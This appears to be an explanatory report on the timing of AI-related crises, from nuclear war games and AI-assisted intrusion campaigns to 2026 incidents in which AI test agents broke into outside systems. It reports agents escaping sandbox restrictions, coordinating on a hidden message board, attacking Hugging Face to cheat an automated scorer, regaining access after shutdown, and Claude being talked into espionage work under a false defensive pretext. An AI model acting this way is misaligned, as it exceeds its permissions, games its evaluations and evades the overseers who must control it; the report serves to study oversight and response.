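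Even a war game built around an AI failure ran at this slower pace. In the game, held at Stanford's Hoover Institution, Keating was in a group that played senior Chinese commanders in a standoff over Taiwan. The group chose to switch on a system that would coordinate their ships' defences and had reached 95% accuracy in tests, on condition that a person give the final order to fire. A few days later in the script, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American soldiers. Calls for revenge in Washington followed, along with joint patrols by the US and Taiwanese navies and intelligence that the United States was about to declare a formal alliance with Taiwan. Although the deaths took only moments, the steps towards war were political, and governments could have interrupted them.

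In a crisis like this, the slow part is working out what the other side intends. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) argues that AI systems can flag unusual activity and generate possible responses within seconds, but can't speed up judging intentions nearly as much. Governments tend to take precautions in the meantime, because raising readiness requires less certainty than concluding that an attack is under way. The opponent then has to interpret those precautions. Faster warning could therefore lead to more military moves per day without anyone understanding the situation sooner.

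A crisis that lasts days may still include a decision that leaders have to make within minutes. If they order a nuclear strike by mistake, it hardly matters how much time diplomats would otherwise have had.

### Whether people would really decide

Many experts doubt that any government would let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on this principle in November 2024. AI Frontiers adds that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, don't want to give up the most important decision of their lives. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

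The war games support the same conclusion. In the game that Keating joined, every group kept a person in charge of firing, however dangerous the crisis became. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts played a similar game in 48 teams, as advisers to an American president. Some teams were told that a new AI-enabled weapon was highly accurate, and others that it was less accurate. The training of its crew also varied. Neither difference significantly affected the teams' choices.

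That result is less reassuring than it looks. It could mean that people are cautious about such weapons whatever the specifications, or that they pay little attention to how reliable a system is, which would be a bad habit in a real crisis. With only 48 teams, the study might also have missed a modest effect. The players also had time to talk, so their caution is much better evidence of how people set rules beforehand than of what an officer would do with 30 seconds left.

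One objection to requiring human approval is that it can take too long. A ship's crew may have to let its defences fire automatically because a missile will arrive before anyone can approve the shot, and a network may need to respond to an intrusion just as fast. The objection is strongest for nuclear launch, where fear of losing the ability to retaliate has weakened central control over the weapons. By most accounts, the Soviet system known as Perimeter would have contacted the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack and, if no one replied, passed launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

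A person with the authority to decide can also leave the judgement to an AI system. *Preventing a flash war* imagines a system that reports Chinese paratroopers on their way to Taiwan and proposes several responses. With only minutes to act, the commander can't verify the report or consult the contingency plans, and may simply approve what the system recommends. On the Lawfare podcast, Keating asked what having a "human in the loop" means if all of that human's information comes from AI.

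Psychologists call this deference automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which some participants in a monitoring task had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. They did worse than participants without the aid. They missed events it failed to flag and followed its wrong recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other, fully reliable indicators. The article also mentions Patriot missile crews whose misplaced confidence in their system's identification of friend and foe led to friendly-fire deaths in 2003.

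These measurements come from people doing ordinary monitoring tasks and from crews in combat, so they don't show how often a head of government would defer. In the best-known nuclear case, the officer did not defer. A Soviet early-warning system showed incoming American missiles in 1983, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction. His system did not use AI. The concern in the article is that a future officer who had learned to trust a much better system would be less inclined to doubt it. According to the article, faster and better detection could instead give leaders more time to think, and there is too little evidence to settle the matter.

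The danger of deferring to an AI would depend on what it advised. AI Frontiers reports a study by King's College London in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Keating notes that other researchers have obtained less escalatory choices by changing the instructions. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and concluded that nobody knows where the escalation comes from. Such results are a poor basis for predicting what a military's own system would recommend.

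In the spring of 2026, people acted on a machine's error without any automated exchange. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst at Special Operations Command had prepared it with a language model, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. They called off the operation when officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026).

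The account relies on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". It is unclear how long each step took, but there was time for the report to circulate, forces to prepare and somebody to check the cargo.

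## How long AI-assisted intrusion campaigns take

People have used AI agents to break into computer systems many times since 2025, and investigators have timed some of these campaigns to the minute. An intruder often gets from the first machine to a second in less than an hour, but a whole campaign can take from two days to many months.

In all these cases, people decided to launch the attacks and directed the agents, unlike in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

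### The stages of an intrusion

Attackers usually start a campaign by choosing a target. They then get into its network, move from the first machine to others, steal data or disrupt systems, and use what they took, for instance to demand a ransom.

How long attackers take to choose a target depends on whether they want a particular victim. If any victim will do, they can use software to search the internet for weaknesses and begin almost at once. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that "might once have gone unnoticed for years". Attackers who want one particular victim may have to study its staff and suppliers for months.

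Entry takes seconds for an intruder with a working password or key, but without one it may take weeks or never succeed. Published figures rarely cover this stage because most measure time from entry. Criminals who specialize in breaking in often pass their access on to a ransomware group, which locks the victim's files and demands payment. This hand-off took more than eight hours in 2022 and only 22 seconds in 2025, according to Endigest's summary of figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. An interval that short presumably means the two groups had already made a deal.

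Three security companies publish yearly figures on the timing of intrusions. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another in the same network. Unit 42, the incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, measures the time from entry to data theft. Unit 42's latest results come from more than 750 cases between October 2024 and September 2025, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports dwell time, the time from an intruder's entry to detection.

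| Measure | Latest figure | Year before | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, criminal groups (CrowdStrike) | 29 minutes | about 48 minutes | average |
| Shortest breakout time (CrowdStrike) | 27 seconds | 51 seconds | record case |
| Entry to data theft (Unit 42) | 72 minutes | 285 minutes | fastest quarter of cases |
| Dwell time (Mandiant) | 14 days | 11 days | median |

In another record case, data theft began within four minutes of entry (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*). Most thefts take much longer. The 72-minute figure applies only to the fastest quarter of Unit 42's cases.

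Intruders are getting faster while victims take longer to notice them, but the two trends mostly concern different intruders. Criminals who want money move quickly and often announce themselves with a ransom demand, which ends the dwell time, while spies try to stay hidden. Endigest gives Mandiant's figure for dwell time as 122 days in espionage cases and cases of North Korean workers hired under false identities. Mandiant attributes the higher overall median largely to a group of intruders who stay for a long time on devices that ordinary monitoring doesn't cover. The median has still fallen over the long term, from 146 days in 2015, according to Fixed Intel.

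A short dwell time therefore isn't always good news for defenders, since the attackers may simply have finished early. When a theft takes hours and the victim takes days to notice it, the victim is too late to prevent it and can only limit what happens afterwards, for example by cancelling stolen passwords. In 34% of Mandiant's cases, the victims learned of the intrusion from someone outside the organization.

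No comparable figures exist for the last stage, in which attackers use what they took. They can use a stolen password to enter the next system within minutes, while fraudsters can exploit stolen personal data for years.

### How far to trust these figures

The figures describe the companies' own cases rather than intrusions in general. Organizations tend to call in Mandiant or Unit 42 after a serious breach, so attacks that failed early are probably underrepresented. Breakout time is similarly biased because it can only be measured when an intruder reaches a second machine. All three companies also sell protection against fast attackers and benefit when customers worry about speed.

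Record cases are a poor guide to what a defender should expect, since CrowdStrike's average breakout time is more than 60 times as long as the fastest it has recorded. The fastest case matters mainly because it shows that human approval can take too long.

It is also unclear how much of the acceleration comes from AI. The announcement of Unit 42's report credits AI with speeding up attacks, but CrowdStrike's average breakout time had already fallen from 84 minutes in 2022 to 62 in 2023, when few criminals had useful AI tools. Mandiant puts more weight on human and systemic failures. AI has probably added to an existing trend. All three reports cover a period before the attack tools of autumn 2026 appeared, so they may overstate how long attackers using those tools take.

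### Campaigns with known dates

At 04:33 UTC on 1 November 2026, an intruder used a valid key to enter the cloud accounts of Barracuda, an American security company. Within minutes, the intruder was checking what the key gave access to. Over the next day, the intruder used passwords and keys stored in one system to get into another, and had touched about ten cloud accounts by the last recorded activity, at 23:31 on 2 November. *Forty-four hours* (Kjoelen, 2026) gives this timeline on Barracuda's behalf, though the times it reports are 43 hours apart.

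The traces matched ARTEX, an AI-driven framework for testing network security. Its developer published it in July 2026 for authorized tests, in which a company pays someone to attack its network and report the weaknesses. One AI agent plans the next step and others carry it out. Criminals and state-aligned groups adopted ARTEX within weeks, typically with a person steering it at key moments.

The 43 hours do not include the time it took to get the key. Barracuda had given the key to a supplier, an AI company, and failed to cancel it when the supplier's work ended. In October someone broke into the supplier's systems and apparently found it. If the campaign is counted from that break-in, it may have begun weeks before anyone broke into Barracuda's own accounts.

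Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, reported an even faster intrusion. They said their AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside testers, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. The 12 hours cover only gaining access. A thief would also have had to find a use for the data and avoid being caught, and a spy might have wanted to stay for months.

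A campaign against the Mexican government took much longer. In February, Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported that an unknown person had used Claude to find weaknesses in government networks, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft of tax and voter data. The article, based on research by the Israeli startup Gambit Security, said the activity lasted about a month. Gambit later extended that to about seven weeks, from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026). The attacker compromised at least nine public bodies and stole 195 million records. That averages one new organization every five or six days, although the intrusions may have overlapped.

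Gambit found that the attacker combined manual work with AI, which greatly reduced the time needed once inside the networks. One person would be unlikely to have breached nine government bodies in seven weeks without AI, but that was still long enough for an alert government to have interrupted the campaign after the first few thefts.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known state-linked case, in which a group used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The group got into a small number of its targets. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went. It told the public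 in November.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work on its own. The group had persuaded Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests, according to Paul Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The 80 to 90% is a share of the work, and the time could be divided quite differently. If an agent finishes in an hour and then waits until the next morning for someone to approve the next target, the person sets the pace. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

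Anthropic could respond during the campaign because the attackers depended on accounts that it could close. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware don't need such accounts.

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November 2026 that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which was Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

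The theft also shows that the stages of a long campaign can differ greatly in length. Binance could have stopped it during the months of preparation by recognizing a false interview. But nobody can normally reverse a cryptocurrency transfer once the network has confirmed it, so there was probably very little time to save the money itself.

### What AI shortens

AI agents mainly speed up the parts of an intrusion that involve searching, trial and error, and reading. They can examine a network at any hour, retry a failed attempt with small changes, and sort through far more stolen files than a person could. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, finds that such tools increase the speed and scale of intrusions but don't change the attackers' methods or the weaknesses they exploit.

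How much a campaign gains from this depends on what else it involves. Suppose that AI makes part of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Then

new total time = unchanged part + (accelerated part ÷ s).

In a hypothetical case, a planned theft takes 90 days of preparation that AI can't shorten, followed by four days inside the network. If agents do the work inside the network ten times as fast, the total falls from 94 days to 90.4, or by about 4%. For a criminal who needs only half a day of preparation, the same speedup cuts the total from 4.5 days to 0.9, which is five times as fast. This difference is why attacks on random victims can become much faster while a theft like the one at Binance still takes months.

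The parts of a campaign that AI hasn't sped up mostly depend on people. People choose the targets, and ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that they still supervise the runs. Sham interviews take as long as the interviewees take to answer, although AI can help conduct many at once. An agent also can't hurry a victim who is deciding whether to pay.

Access depends partly on luck. Barracuda's intruder got in with a key that someone had forgotten to cancel. The intruder then searched a group of servers for cryptocurrency wallets, but the company kept none there.

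AI lets attackers try many more organizations, though it doesn't make any particular one more likely to leave a key exposed. Suppose one in a hundred has left such a key where an attacker can find it. An attacker who checks 300 organizations has a 95% chance of finding at least one key. People checking two organizations a day would need 150 days, and AI agents checking a hundred a day would need three. Attackers who don't care whom they hit can therefore depend much less on luck by checking more organizations. An attacker targeting one particular power company or ministry still has to wait for it to make a mistake, or create an opportunity some other way.

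*ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) describes attackers as trading stealth for speed. Hundreds of rapid attempts leave traces that a good monitoring system should notice. The NCSC therefore considers current tools easy to detect, but warns that later ones may be quieter. For now, defenders may be alerted earlier but have less time to respond. Spies gain less from this trade because much of the information they want won't reach the network until months after they break in.

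### The autumn of 2026

The individual attacks of autumn 2026 were fast. The FBI's alert of 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions intrusions with ARTEX that went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes more than 270 commands in an hour, about one every 13 seconds. But together the attacks make up a single emergency that has grown over months, and governments were slow to see it.

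In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Criminals and other attackers were using ARTEX by August. Yet on 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still expected the rise in the coming months, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

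Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise had been under way for eight to twelve weeks before the agency announced it, although its staff may have known sooner. Each victim sees only its own break-in, however obvious, so someone has to collect and compare reports from many victims to detect a rise. Some victims report late or not at all.

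One of the few public counts comes from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, as Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026). Daily reports rose from at most about seven to 52, or roughly three doublings. If the rise was steady over the five months or so since spring, each doubling took about seven weeks. If it began only in September, as in Britain, each took less than two weeks. The count is rough evidence, because one breach at a shared supplier can lead many companies to file reports, and in many of the cases investigators suspect AI but have not confirmed it. In either case, the number of reports grew over weeks, while individual attacks took hours or days.

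On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October, but it did not identify the attackers or say how many victims there were (Skinner 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). US officials blamed most of the recent outages at federal agencies and Microsoft on technical faults. CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents with AI attack tools but would not say how many federal agencies they affected (Greig 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The total harm is therefore hard to judge. Some attacks caused downtime while others left the intruders with a foothold for later use (Faisal 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*), so part of the damage may still be to come.

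A single attack and the wave as a whole need responses at different speeds. For single attacks, the FBI wants computers to take the first steps automatically and staff to review them afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). These steps include cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected systems, which are both easy to undo, as an action envelope requires. CISA recommends that organizations name in advance the people who may carry out containment measures that managers have already approved and tested.

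Governments have weeks or months to respond to the wave of intrusions, which is enough time to share warnings across borders and urge organizations to fix known weaknesses. Canada's cybersecurity agency, for example, contributed to CISA's alert. The NCSC believes that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

Withdrawing the tools has worked less well. ARTEX's developer took it off the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. According to ThreatRoundup, a search of internet data up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, and 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the number of attackers is smaller. The removal came about three months after the release, so anyone who wanted the tool could already have kept a copy.

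Organizations had longer to remove the weaknesses these tools look for. The intruder used Barracuda's forgotten key on 1 November, at least four months after the Five Eyes warning, and cancelling the key would have taken minutes.

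## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies found out that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests, without being told to. The largest and best-documented case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Both companies published timelines that are exact to the minute in places. By these timelines, the incident lasted anywhere from 13 hours to three months, depending on which events are taken as its start and end.

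OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents had to work without internet access, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

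### Two months of warning signs

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the first irregular behaviour to 8 May. An agent in a training run had a task it could not complete offline. It tried to reach the internet and failed, but left a file on an internal server that other agents also used. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May some agents had internet access.

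Around that date, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about this, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board.

A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator access to the shared server. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

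The run continued, and late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and caused an outage. The next day, investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of the server, and they shut it down. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

The repair had lasted less than two days. OpenAI had fixed the weakness it knew about, and the agents found another. The episode fits Gruetzemacher's warning that lifting containment too early can restore almost the same danger.

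### Four and a half days in July

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the first of which took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the campaign lasted about four and a half days and that the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions by the agents on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, the day of the break-in. The 11 July total averages one action every 11 seconds. But Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 total actions failed or led nowhere. The pace of the actions is therefore a poor measure of how quickly the agents made progress.

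The agents moved much faster at some stages than at others. They had been on the internet for a little over three days when they first obtained internal information from Hugging Face's systems, at 04:38 on 11 July. They ran their first command there at 16:07, and by 17:58 they were running commands on several machines. They went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

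The agents took less than two hours to get from one machine to several. Security companies call the time for roughly this step "breakout time", and CrowdStrike puts the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the agents don't seem to have been unusually fast at this stage. They were unusual mainly in their number and persistence.

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on the message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They joined gradually, although hundreds began using a technique within hours of one agent discovering it. OpenAI had started all of the agents for its own tests and they were not copying themselves, so the attack could never involve more agents than OpenAI was running.

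The break-in began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says that its AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, and that it has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". This suggests that the weekend delayed its response somewhat.

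Hugging Face also investigated the attack quickly, using language models to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to an open-weight model on its own hardware, and now advises others to have one ready in advance.

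### Finding out whose agents they were

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. It did not know whose they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer that wanted to know whether the attack had affected its own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, on the basis of a talk by OpenAI staff.)

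The alert that eventually led OpenAI to the answer came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and was about a different problem, agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and one agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

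The responders found passwords and keys belonging to Hugging Face among the agents' files. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two because the attacker had stolen them. The companies then realized that they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

For a week after it cut off the attack, Hugging Face knew that AI agents were responsible but not who was running them. The two American companies had a business relationship, and they found the connection on the day they compared their findings. If this happened between the government networks of two rival countries, the victim could blame the wrong country during that week, and both governments would be reluctant to share a list of stolen passwords with each other.

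Shutting everything down took longer still. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with the family of models most responsible, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version. Material left behind by the original agents also remained after they were stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model came across this material on 19 July and used it to regain administrator access.

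### How the starting point changes the verdict

The incident looks slow or fast depending on when one starts counting:

| Starting point | Until the break-in at Hugging Face (11 July) | Until OpenAI linked the attack to its agents (20 July) | Until OpenAI's disclosure (21 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First file left on the server, 20 April | 82 days | 91 days | 92 days |
| First irregular behaviour that OpenAI describes, 8 May | 64 days | 73 days | 74 days |
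| An OpenAI team notices, about 26 May | 46 days | 55 days | 56 days |
| Security alert, 27 June | 14 days | 23 days | 24 days |
| Renewed internet access, 8 July | 3 days | 12 days | 13 days |
| Break-in, 11 July | – | 9 days | 10 days |

The first row comes from a list of events at the end of OpenAI's report. According to that list, an agent first wrote a file to the server on 20 April, 18 days before the incident where the main text begins. OpenAI doesn't explain what that agent was doing, so it is hard to say whether the file is connected to the later events.

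The onset could reasonably be dated to 8 May. OpenAI says the model that drove the attack was in training while the message board existed and agents could reach the internet, and it believes that training reinforced such behaviour. The July attack may therefore have grown out of habits from May and June. The onset could also be dated to 8 July, because OpenAI had shut down the old server by then, and the agents had to find a new way out and set up a new message board. OpenAI also found no evidence connecting the attack to an episode on 26 May, when agents used other people's accounts at Hugging Face.

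Measured from 8 July, the agents took three days to break into another company, and the developer took 12 to realize it. But the problem had been building since 8 May, and staff noticed parts of it at least three times in those two months. The longer timeline is more useful for preventing the next incident, because the chances to prevent this one all came before 11 July.

The time available to respond also depends on what counts as detection. If OpenAI detected the problem in late May, it had about 46 days to prevent the break-in. If it detected the problem on 27 June, it had 14 days. If only the alert of 19 July counts, detection came eight days too late, since nobody could undo the theft of Hugging Face's private code and data. For Hugging Face's staff, the emergency took place over one weekend. They could not see what was happening on OpenAI's server in May and June. Agents had already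 used Hugging Face's platform in May, but through other people's accounts, so the staff probably had little reason to see this as a warning.

### How much sooner an alarm could have come

OpenAI has since expanded a monitoring system that checks its agents' actions and reads their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI estimates that if the system had been running at the time, it would have alerted the security team "more than a day" before the break-in. The alert would have come by the early hours of 10 July, at least nine days before the one that started the actual response. The responders took five and a half hours on 19 July, and at that speed they would have had most of a day to spare.

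The estimate is plausible but generous to OpenAI. The company was judging its own system on an incident it already understood. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, staff received an alert and let the run continue.

New rules are supposed to make that less likely. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rules could still fail if staff make a misjudgement like the one on 27 June, when they had little doubt about what the agents were doing and thought it was acceptable.

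Fortune also cites research, some of it by scientists at Anthropic, showing that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its motives. In July, the agents' chains of thought mostly did reflect their motives. The agents wrote openly about their plans to deceive the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. Agents that tried to mislead reviewers would probably take longer to detect.

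### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* treats the Anthropic and Meta cases as a sign of an industry-wide problem.

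The Anthropic incidents began with a mistake people made while setting up the test. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The 12-day figure for OpenAI is counted from the escape, but Claude had internet access from the start of the test, so there was no escape to count from. When the mistake was made, there was no misbehaviour for a monitoring system to detect.

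It is much less clear how long Anthropic, Meta and Google took to discover their incidents. All three disclosed them in the two months or so after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, which may mean they searched old test records for similar cases. If so, some incidents could have gone unnoticed for a long time, and might have remained so if Hugging Face had said nothing.

Some of OpenAI's other incidents took longer to come to light than the attack on Hugging Face. In June an agent got around the restrictions on an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records. The Australian authorities learned of the breach only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), at least two months after it happened. This incident came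 closest to a diplomatic matter because the victim was a foreign government, which was warned too late to do anything but investigate.

OpenAI's agents also used a small German wiki as a message board. The wiki's administrator was already deleting the agents' pages in June, although Paubox's *OpenAI agent took over a small German wiki for three months* says that the activity went undetected for three months. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* quotes an agent's remark on 19 June that the pages were being deleted in alphabetical order. Much like Hugging Face in July, the administrator could see the activity but had no obvious way of knowing that it came from OpenAI.

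An incident at one company can also contribute to an incident at another. OpenAI describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack, reused an access key that another company's agent had left publicly accessible.

### How test accidents differ from other emergencies

The Hugging Face attack provides a rare measurement of how fast a large group of agents can get through a real company's defences without human direction. It also shows how long people took to notice the attack, decide what to do, and find out who was responsible. Other emergencies would probably involve similar delays, since these had little to do with what the agents were trying to do.

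The agents weren't trying to do harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Forlini that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it asked for a simulation instead of carrying the command out. An agent with the same access that wanted to destroy data could have started at once. The 13 hours are therefore the time the agents took to reach a position from which they could have done severe damage. How long the damage itself would have taken is unknown, but deleting things is usually quick.

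Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits the agent if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals of its own. An agent with malicious goals might hide from people and try to keep running after a shutdown. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could stop them whenever it chose. It could not do this in an emergency where copies were running elsewhere.

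The tests also don't show how often such incidents would happen in ordinary use. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an impossible task, a lot of time and few safeguards are more likely to look for a way around the rules. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. That setup makes such emergencies rarer, but there is no reason to think it would slow them down.

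The discovery times probably make detection look faster than it is, because they include only incidents that somebody has discovered. If an agent broke into a system in June and nobody has noticed yet, that case is missing from every comparison, even though it would be one of the slowest to be discovered.

### Pauses and the 35-second stop

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. It had another failure on 20 September, when an internal research model that was supposed to be offline reached an outside chatbot during training. This was the run that continued for two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert. According to TechSpot, the automatic shutdown failed and someone had to stop the run by hand.

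The incident lasted less than three hours. OpenAI then paused all training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed after 11 days, on 1 October.

On 9 November OpenAI presented a system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The system is also meant to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it breaks down itself. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has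 reached the internet.

The five and a half hours on 19 July are counted from the alert, while the 35 seconds are counted from the decision to act, so comparing them doesn't show how much faster OpenAI now responds. Under the rules from August, staff may receive the alert 30 minutes after the system detects a problem and then take another 30 minutes to assess it. With the 35-second halt, the total is just over an hour. At their average pace on 11 July, the agents would take more than 300 actions in that time, about three of them during the halt.

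An hour would still have been enough in July, when the agents took most of a day to get from first accessing Hugging Face's internal data to gaining administrator control. The tracking may matter more than the speed, since OpenAI needed ten days to find the last version of the model it wanted to shut down. But Control Room covers only OpenAI's own research computers, so it could not stop a copy of the model that somebody else was running.

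## How fast stolen or leaked model weights spread and are misused

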